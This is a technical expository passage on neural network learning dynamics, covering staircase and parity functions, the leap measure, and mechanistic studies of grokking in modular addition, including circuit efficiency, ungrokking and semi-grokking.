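In parity, the network has to find all the hidden inputs together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions that depend on the same three inputs:

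$$f_1=x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

The second is called a staircase, since each term extends the previous one by a single input. The difference shows up in the mean squared error of the best prediction one can make from part of the inputs:

| Inputs available | Error on $f_1$ | Error on $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
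| All three | 0 | 0 |

On the staircase function, each input lowers the loss by the same amount as soon as the network can use it, if the network learns the inputs in this order. On the parity function, a network that uses only two of the three inputs does no better than one that uses none.

The staircase also changes which weights get a strong gradient. Of the individual inputs, only $x_1$ correlates with $f_2$, and a network learns it quickly. Once a neuron's weight on $x_1$ is large, its activity depends strongly on $x_1$, and the term $x_1x_2$ then gives the weight on $x_2$ a strong gradient too. The weight on $x_3$ then grows in the same way. For $f_1$, all three weights have to grow together from a weak signal.

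Abbe and colleagues proved that this affects how much data a two-layer network needs. Very wide networks that see each example once can learn $f_2$, but not $f_1$, with a number of examples that grows in proportion to $n$. A method that only adjusts weights on a fixed set of features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples for either function. The network's advantage on $f_2$ comes from its ability to build new features out of what it has already learned.

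Their condition, the merged-staircase property, is that the terms of the function can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. The terms needn't form a single chain. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has the property because the four single terms introduce all the inputs before the product. But $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ lacks it because the last term introduces two new inputs. The condition is necessary, and it is sufficient apart from some exceptional choices of coefficients, such as certain symmetric ones, where the network gets stuck.

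### The leap of a function

Most functions lie somewhere between a staircase and a pure parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined a number to place them on that scale. Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of inputs in the function's terms. The *leap* is

$$\mathrm{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\;\big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|$$

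In words, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make this number as small as possible. The staircase $f_2$ has leap 1 and the parity $f_1$ has leap 3. The terms of $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ add one, two and then three new inputs, so this function also has leap 3.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network learning a function of leap $L$ from fresh examples needs about

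$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step involves $n$ inputs, which brings the total computing time to about $n^{\max(L,2)}$. Only the largest leap counts in these formulas, because the slowest stage dominates the total.

For a function of six hidden inputs among 100, leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $10^{10}$ |
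| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | $10^{4}$ |
| The full staircase from $x_1$ to $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 1 | 100 |

Adding one halfway term thus reduces the training needed by a factor of a million. It does so by changing the task, since the training objective now rewards the network for getting the halfway product right.

In an experiment with $n=100$, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a function with four terms, which were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in four stages separated by plateaus. The stages took roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps, as expected from leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Five-layer networks also showed the plateaus, which became more distinct as $n$ increased. Training again moved from saddle to saddle, and the number of inputs the network still had to find together determined how long it stayed near each saddle.

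The conjecture assumes that the inputs are independent and either evenly split between 1 and −1 or drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The function may depend only on a small, fixed number of inputs, and its coefficients must avoid a set of exceptional values. The network must be fully connected, with starting weights that favour no direction. Abbe and colleagues' proof covers only two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and nested terms that each bring in at least two new inputs (counting repeated powers). It also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that the weights are repeatedly rescaled or capped. The experiments used none of these training modifications, so they are probably needed only for the proof, but the general claim remains a conjecture.

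The proof also shows that, for a single product, the weights move very little, even relative to their small starting values, until the search is within a logarithmic factor of its end. If one stops there and trains only the second layer, the network cannot fit the target at all. A researcher who inspects a checkpoint may therefore find almost nothing useful in it even though a mechanism is forming.

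### Where the leap stops being a good guide

Real inputs are rarely balanced and independent, and parity is much easier to learn when they are unbalanced. Suppose each input in $f_1=x_1x_2x_3$ has an average of $\mu$ instead of zero. Then $x_1$ alone has a covariance of $\mu^2-\mu^4$ with the label, which is about 0.04 if $\mu$ is 0.2. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel proved in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (2025) that a random shift of this kind gives most sparse functions a leap of 1. A two-layer network can then learn any of them from about $n^2$ examples.

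This suggests that tasks where partial solutions bring no benefit at all are unusual in practice. But "efficient" here refers to how the amount of computation grows with $n$, and the constant factor can be enormous. With ten hidden inputs and the same $\mu$ of 0.2, the signal from one input is about $\mu^9$, or five in ten million, so a developer would still see a very long plateau.

The leap also applies specifically to learners that measure only correlations with the label itself. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) points out that such learners can be arbitrarily less efficient than methods that may use any average over the data. For example, the target $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is a bell-curve variable, has no correlation with $z$ and a leap of 3. But $y^3$ does correlate with $z$, so cubing the labels first makes the task much easier. Cornacchia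 and colleagues note that gradient descent can gain a similar advantage by reusing the same examples.

Newer measures take this into account. *The Generative Leap* (2025), which studies Gaussian inputs, defines a version of the leap that allows any transformation of the label, and proves that this version is never larger than the original. Pure parity on balanced inputs remains hard under the newer measures because transforming its label doesn't help. The label has only two values, so any function of it is just the label multiplied by one constant and added to another.

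A low leap can also be misleading when many inputs are relevant. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a function that contains each input as a separate term, plus the product of half of them. Its leap is 1 because the separate terms have already introduced every input. But learning the product afterwards is still essentially a parity problem over half the inputs, so the network can find out which inputs matter without getting any closer to combining them. The paper's "hierarchical staircase" functions therefore limit how many earlier terms a new term may draw on.

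This second difficulty may well be the more important one for a mechanism with several components, because a network can contain all of them and still have no easy next step that combines them.

### Intermediate results in transformers

Transformers show comparable behaviour on tasks closer to language. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studied sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous three. During training, the test loss levelled off at values matching those of simpler predictors that use fewer preceding symbols. The paper also proves that the gradient nearly vanishes at these simpler solutions. Using one preceding symbol gives better predictions than ignoring the context, so partial solutions lower the loss much as they do for staircase functions, but the loss curve can still have plateaus.

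Parity itself remains hard to learn for transformers that must give the answer directly, but it becomes much easier if they write out intermediate results. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses a transformer that first multiplies the hidden inputs in pairs and receives a reward for each correct pair. The expected reward is proportional to a sum over the pairs, where each pair contributes the product of the attention on its two correct inputs. With eight hidden inputs, the first stage therefore consists of four separate problems with two inputs each, instead of one problem with eight.

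Revealing even one intermediate result reduces the number of examples needed to learn a parity. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities in which each answer depends on three bits. If one of these bits is already known, two unknown inputs remain, and a model can learn the problem from a number of examples roughly proportional to the sequence length. By the leap formula, three unknown inputs would need a number roughly proportional to the square of the sequence length.

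Pure parity and staircases differ mainly in how many training steps they require. In both, the weights can move steadily in the right direction, and with parity they do so even though no part is useful without the others. But each additional input that the network must find at the same time multiplies the number of steps by roughly $n$. For a planner, the corresponding number would be how many parts training still has to assemble together after it has built every part that improves performance as soon as it is added. A gradual route is feasible if one or two such parts remain, but with six, the route may exist and still be far too long for any real training run.

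## Modular addition: how the generalising circuit grows before test loss falls

Most of the parity networks saw new examples at every step, so they could lower their loss only by finding the hidden inputs. A network that groks first memorises its training examples, which brings its training loss close to zero, so it is less obvious why a better mechanism should keep growing. To find out, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned by the end of training, then went back through its checkpoints to see when that algorithm formed. It began to form about 8,000 steps before the test loss fell. During that time the training loss hardly changed but the weights shrank, so the training objective, which also penalises large weights, was still falling.

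### The network and its training

The task is addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830, and was tested on the rest. Each input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign.

The network is a one-layer transformer that turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 values. Four attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, and 512 ReLU neurons process that information. A final matrix turns the neurons' activity into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The higher an answer's score, the more probability the network gives it.

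Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs using AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so one epoch is one step. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the product of the learning rate and weight decay, which is 0.1 per cent. A weight that no longer receives a gradient from the loss therefore halves about every 700 epochs, and anything that survives for thousands of epochs must be helping to reduce the training loss.

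The network soon answered every training pair correctly. Its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers much as you add hours on a clock face, but its circle has 113 positions instead of 12. On a clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, and a turn that passes 360 degrees starts again from zero, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

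It first represents each number $a$ by the two coordinates of a point on a circle, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Here $w=2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how many times the points go round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 113. The network then combines the coordinates of the two inputs by the rules for adding angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
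$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The last step needs only a matrix multiplication, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store. The middle step is harder because it multiplies one input by the other.

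In 3+4 modulo 5, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 sits at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first rule gives $(-0.809)(0.309)-(-0.588)(-0.951)=-0.809$, and the second gives $(-0.588)(0.309)+(-0.809)(-0.951)=0.588$. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, or two units, so the answer is 2. The second column below shows the score of each possible answer. The third repeats the calculation at frequency 2, where each unit is a turn of 144 degrees.

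| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. Adding the second frequency increases the gap to 2.5, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

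Using several frequencies matters even more with 113 positions. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right answer. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies but negative at frequency 52. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

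### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm, which the network had learned in training, by applying a Fourier transform to its weights and activations. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, which can have 56 distinct frequencies when there are 113 positions. Random embeddings would contain all 56 in similar amounts. In the trained embeddings only six were noticeably strong, and the rest of the network made substantial use of only five, called the key frequencies.

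The matrix that produces the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, and the remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Nanda and colleagues found that the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity along these ten directions. Most individual neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using waves of a single frequency and their products explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activity. Five waves in $a+b-c$ explained 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

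The attention heads appeared to do some of the multiplying. The share of attention each head gave to the first number was close to one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. A head multiplies this share by information about the numbers, which produces products of waves, and two heads seemed to work this way. The other two had nearly opposite attention patterns and similar outputs, so the wave parts cancelled and the pair mainly amplified the embeddings.

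A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss again:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with the five fitted waves | 0.00000005 |
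| Delete everything in the scores except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Delete only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the last change leaves the network worse than guessing. The changes that keep only the proposed algorithm mostly improve the loss, which suggests that the parts they removed were slightly harmful. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave the same results, though each had its own set of three or four key frequencies.

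### Restricted loss and excluded loss

The last two kinds of deletion suggest a way to track the algorithm during training. For each possible answer, the network's scores form a 113 by 113 table with one entry per input pair. Any such table equals a weighted sum of 12,769 terms, each a wave in $a$ multiplied by a wave in $b$ (counting the constant as a wave).

*Restricted loss* is the loss computed from only 21 of these terms, with all the others set to zero. The 21 terms are the constant and, for each of the five key frequencies, the four products of waves that appear in the angle-addition rules above. Together, the four products give the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Restricted loss therefore estimates how well the generalising circuit would do if nothing else in the network interfered with its answers.

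*Excluded loss* instead removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and computes the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should not depend on any particular frequency. They should be spread thinly over thousands of terms, so removing a few should barely affect them. If the excluded loss is close to the ordinary training loss, the network is relying on memorised answers. The further it rises above the training loss, the more of the network's success on the training pairs comes from the circuit.

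Both measures use key frequencies read from the finished network. Excluded loss can also be calculated without knowing these, by computing it for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. The resulting curves look broadly similar.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
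|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Already very low |
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Begins to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |

In the first phase, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the waves it will later use. During circuit formation, it gradually switches from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm while still answering the training pairs correctly. This phase lasts 8,000 epochs, during which the training and test losses show no visible change.

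Performance on the test set improves abruptly during cleanup, when the network sheds most of what it memorised. A usable circuit already exists by then. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the key frequencies in the scores at earlier checkpoints, which improved the network's accuracy. Much of the plateau in test accuracy therefore came from memorised material interfering with the circuit's answers rather than from the lack of a circuit.

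All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. The restricted loss fell before the test loss in every network. A two-layer transformer also showed a fairly smooth change in excluded loss before it grokked, although spikes in its loss made the curves messier.

### What the circuit contributes while the training loss is flat

Since the training loss stays level during circuit formation, the falling part of the objective is the penalty on large weights. The rotation algorithm uses the same few waves for every pair, whereas memorisation has to store thousands of separate answers. A network that moves some of the work to the waves can fit the training pairs equally well with smaller weights, and weight decay keeps moving it in that direction. (With AdamW, this description is only approximate.)

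The circuit's growth comes close to a case where each step brings some benefit. The excluded loss measures the training loss at each checkpoint with the growing circuit removed. Removing the circuit makes the training loss worse long before the test loss improves. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five key frequencies one at a time, and the excluded loss again showed a gradual move from memorising to generalising. A network can therefore benefit from one frequency before it has all five.

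Within a single frequency, though, the circuit needs waves in the embeddings, a way to multiply them, and a matrix that reads off the result. The removal tests act on the final scores, after these parts have combined, so they don't show that each part helped when it first appeared. The evidence that each step helped is therefore good for whole frequencies but much weaker for the parts within them.

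The gain also had a different source than in the staircase functions, where each new input lowered the loss itself. For planners, a flat training loss would therefore not rule out that training is steadily selecting a more general mechanism. Training with weight decay could favour a mechanism that replaced many stored responses with one reusable computation, even if it answered no more training examples correctly.

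### Changing the weight decay and the data

If weight decay drives circuit formation, the circuit should not form without it. When Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to zero, the network memorised the training pairs but never grokked. The excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never started to form.

Weaker weight decay slowed grokking. It took about 3,000 epochs with a weight decay of 3, between 5,000 and 10,000 with 1, and about 20,000 with 0.3. (The paper's appendix gives the first and last figures the other way round, but this contradicts its conclusion that less decay slows grokking, so they are probably swapped.) With a weight decay of only 0.01, a network still grokked but took about 60 times as long as with 1. There was no sign of a sharp threshold in this range.

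Like weight decay, dropout produced grokking when it randomly switched off 20 or 50 per cent of neurons during training. $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, never did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay and dropout both favour computations spread over many neurons, such as the rotation algorithm, while the $\ell_1$ penalty favours using few. These addition networks needed regularisation, but grokking doesn't always require it, since Power and colleagues' division network grokked with no weight decay at all. Nanda and colleagues suspect that sudden instabilities in the optimiser had a similar effect in runs elsewhere that grokked without regularisation.

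The amount of data also mattered. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent it grokked, and with 60 per cent or more it generalised straight away. Changing the modulus had a similar effect. Training on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 53 leaves only about 840 answers to memorise, and the networks generalised only after the researchers raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. The same percentage modulo 401 gives about 48,000 answers, and those networks generalised immediately at every weight decay tried. This is what one would expect if memorising requires larger weights with each extra example, while the rotation algorithm needs about the same weights however many examples there are.

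### Early growth, but not even growth

The circuit's own performance also improved quite abruptly. Nanda and colleagues note that the restricted loss has an inflection point when grokking begins. Restricted loss fell rapidly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000, and test loss did so between about 9,000 and 13,000. The circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs before test loss dropped, but its performance began to improve rapidly only about 1,000 epochs before the drop. Their statement that the circuit forms "well before" grokking is fair if it means that the circuit had started to form, but too strong if it means that the circuit was finished.

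The growth looks smoother on some measures than on others. The excluded loss and the strengths of the five waves in the scores rose smoothly throughout circuit formation. The embeddings were visibly concentrating on a few frequencies by epoch 7,000, but this concentration sped up sharply during cleanup. As in the two-weight model, a steady increase in strength can appear as a late and sudden improvement in the loss.

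Progress itself probably also speeds up somewhat, because each part of the circuit becomes more useful as the others grow. A random search would not move towards the same five frequencies for thousands of epochs, so the experiment is strong evidence that the network did not reach the circuit by a sudden chance jump. The experiment does not show that a mechanism's usefulness grows at a constant rate.

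### Why the circuit consists of waves

The existence of an algorithm doesn't make gradient descent likely to find it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead of assuming them. In an addition table, increasing one input by 1 shifts the row of answers by one place. This shift changes a wave's starting point but not its shape. In a two-layer network with small starting weights, the early gradient therefore separates into a nearly independent piece for each frequency.

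For one neuron and one frequency, let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of the wave in the weights from the two inputs, and $w$ its strength in the weights to the output. Leaving out the waves' starting points, the equations are

$$\frac{du}{dt}=C\,vw-\lambda u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=C\,uw-\lambda v,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=C\,uv-\lambda w,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. This is the early stage of the product model with three weights and a penalty. If all three strengths equal $x$, then $dx/dt=x(Cx-\lambda)$, so the wave grows if it starts above $\lambda/C$ and dies out if it starts below. Weight decay thus acts as a filter on the random starting weights, and too much of it removes everything.

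Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on 80 per cent of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random answers. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training labels, including the random ones, and got nothing right on the test set. With a decay of 0.0001, it learned both the random labels and the rule. With 0.0005, it kept the rule and forgot the random labels, and with 0.001 it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew were concentrated on a single frequency, and the correctly labelled examples drove almost all of their growth.

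*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency. Its random starting weights contain every frequency, and all of them grow at first. The stronger a frequency is, the faster it grows, so one that starts slightly stronger, and whose input and output waves are better aligned, soon dominates the others. The paper compares the random start to drawing lottery tickets. Chance affects which frequency wins, but the gradient drives that frequency's gradual growth throughout.

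These derivations assume small starting weights and, for the most part, training on the complete addition table. They describe how waves emerge from a random start but don't fully cover a network that has already memorised its training set.

He and colleagues studied that case experimentally by training a two-layer network on 75 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 23. They also found that the network memorised first, but they divided the generalisation that followed into two stages. In the first, each neuron's leading frequency kept growing while weight decay pruned its other frequencies, and test loss dropped sharply. In the second, which began around step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100 per cent.

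Unlike in the transformer, the overall size of the weights was still rising during the first of these stages, when most of the improvement on the test set happened. The training loss must therefore still have been shaping the weights, alongside weight decay. The shrinking weights in the transformer are good evidence about what drove that run, but other networks can reach a similar circuit with a different balance between training loss and weight decay.

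### Disagreements about the algorithm

Researchers agree that these networks use waves, but have disagreed about how the middle step combines the two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the Clock and found that small changes to the network produced a different algorithm. When they fixed the attention to treat both inputs equally, the network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They named this the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle.

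The midpoint of two points on a circle lies at half their summed angle. In the example of 3+4 modulo 5, the angles 216 and 288 have their midpoint at 252 degrees, and doubling this gives 504, which is the same as 144. The weakness is that two points on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where it has no angle. The Pizza score therefore contains an extra factor, which shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle:

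$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the altered network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network was only 33 per cent accurate with a single circle but 91 per cent accurate with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

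Later work suggests that the two algorithms are much closer than this. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the signals going into the neurons were nearly identical in both kinds of network, forming the filled disc that comes from adding two points rather than the circle that comes from adding two angles. They conclude that the Clock circuit as originally described "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, the neurons do most of the multiplying, and the attention heads have a smaller role than the first analysis suggested.

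McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the variants have in common. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern across many moduli. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception, since they use every available frequency.

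This dispute has little effect on the evidence for early growth, because restricted and excluded loss are computed by altering the final scores, where the Clock and Pizza formulas both contain the same wave in $a+b-c$. Researchers can therefore establish that a mechanism grew gradually while still disagreeing about how one of its steps works.

### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

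In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied how much the finished circuit depends on the training method. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules, which are ways of computing each neuron's learning signal and turning it into weight changes. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of neurons implementing it varied widely.

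With standard gradients and the Adam optimiser, the circuit in the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons out of 256. The effective size is the number of equally strong neurons that would give the same spread of outgoing weights. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the effective size rose to about 254, with similar accuracy. Neurons dropped out of use when their learning signal was weak compared with their weight decay.

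The smaller circuit took shape during the grokking delay. When the standard network first fitted its training pairs, the spread was 99.7 per cent of the maximum. By the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent, the spread had fallen to between 59 and 67 per cent, and it changed little afterwards. Here too, the network's internal structure changed greatly while it was already answering every training pair correctly. But the size of the final circuit depended on the training method as well as the task, so the number of neurons in a finished circuit is a poor guide to how many parts training had to assemble.

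Some learning rules memorised the training pairs and never generalised within 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in directions that don't affect the network's training outputs. Weight decay should clear these directions once the network fits its data. The average was between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. They argue that a learning signal that doesn't follow the gradient of the loss can keep pushing weight into these directions as fast as weight decay removes it. A network trained with weight decay can then fit every training example but never clear away enough of the memorised solution to generalise.

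## Why test loss stays high while the generalising solution grows

In the modular-addition transformer, test loss stayed high because the memorising solution outweighed a generalising circuit that already worked. This effect, called masking, occurs because a network's output scores are the sum of its parts' contributions. Masking doesn't explain why training later weakens the memorising solution and strengthens the generalising one, and researchers disagree about the reason.

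### How one solution masks another

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are 113 possible answers. The generalising solution adds $g$ to the score of the right answer on every input. The memorising solution adds $m$ to the right answer on training inputs, but on an unseen input it adds $m$ to some wrong answer. All other scores are zero. The cross-entropy losses are then

$$L_{\text{train}}=\ln\!\big(1+112\,e^{-(m+g)}\big),\qquad L_{\text{unseen}}=\ln\!\big(1+e^{m-g}+111\,e^{-g}\big)$$

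| $m$ | $g$ | Training loss | Loss on unseen input | Same, without the memorised part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0007 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.0001 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

Between the top two rows, the generalising solution grows from nothing to a strength that would give the right answer by itself. The loss on the unseen input stays at 8.0 because it depends mainly on the gap between the two solutions, and the memorising solution has grown by the same amount. Testing only the network's behaviour in the second row would therefore show no sign of the rule. The network's answer becomes right only when $g$ overtakes $m$.

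The training loss depends only on the sum $m+g$. Masking therefore does not raise this loss, and the errors it causes on unseen inputs produce no gradient that would remove it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured the contributions of the generalising solution and memorisation in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They credited the part of the scores that matched the rotation algorithm's waves to the generalising solution and the rest to memorisation. The network answered every training pair correctly by step 200. Both contributions to the right answer then rose until about step 1,500, by which time the generalising one was larger. But the test loss did not begin to fall until about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

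In the invented example, the test loss would already be low once the generalising part outweighed the memorising part. The delay of 2,000 steps probably comes from how Varma and colleagues measured the two parts. They measured only the score of the right answer, whereas masking comes from the scores of wrong answers. They also acknowledge that their method tends to overstate the generalising part. After step 4,000, memorisation added almost nothing to the scores of right answers, yet the test loss kept falling. They think the network was still reducing the scores of wrong answers on unseen pairs.

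### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay favoured the rotation algorithm because it could fit the training pairs with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues generalise this idea by calling a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

They argue that grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To check that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, they simulated two fixed answer tables, each with an adjustable strength equal to the product of two weights, as in the earlier two-weight model. The memorising table's weights started at 0 and 1, so it grew immediately. The generalising table's weights started at 0 and 0.005, so it became noticeable only after about 2,500 steps. The simulated test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalising table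 was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables started equally strong, there was no delay.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data, since only the memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than generalising for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

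The invented example can show what happens on either side of it. Suppose the two circuits use separate weights, and that one unit of score needs a weight norm of 1 from the rule and $c$ from memorisation. The penalty is then proportional to $c^2m^2+g^2$. For a fixed training loss, and so a fixed $m+g$, it is smallest when $g=c^2m$. With $m+g=14$ this gives:

| Cost of memorising, $c$ | $m$ | $g$ | Loss on unseen input |
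|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (large training set) | 2.8 | 11.2 | 0.002 |
| 1 (critical size) | 7 | 7 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 (small training set) | 11.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Stronger weight decay scales the whole penalty, so it doesn't change the ratio of $g$ to $m$. The critical size should therefore not depend on the strength of weight decay, though the time to reach the balance may. If weight norm and score are related differently, the solution with the lowest penalty can consist entirely of one circuit.

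To test how dataset size affects the weight norm each solution needs, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much of the table that over 95 per cent of their output came from the waves. To produce scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. The results varied a lot between random starts, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

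### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete addition table, then continued training them on a small subset of it. The rule still fitted every example in the subset, but when the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect.

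As predicted, the fall was sharp as a function of subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results. Ungrokking is strong evidence that, in these networks, weight decay keeps the rule only while the rule can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation needs. A general mechanism that training has already built, such as a planner, could disappear in the same way if a set of stored responses could fit later training data with smaller weights.

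Near the critical dataset size, the network might instead settle on a mixture of memorising and generalising solutions and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows this but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55 per cent at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100 per cent as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that this network had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

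However, the critical size depends on the network's starting point, because that affects which circuits training finds. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokking networks settled at that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that their concept of critical size is oversimplified.

### A sparse subnetwork and a dense one

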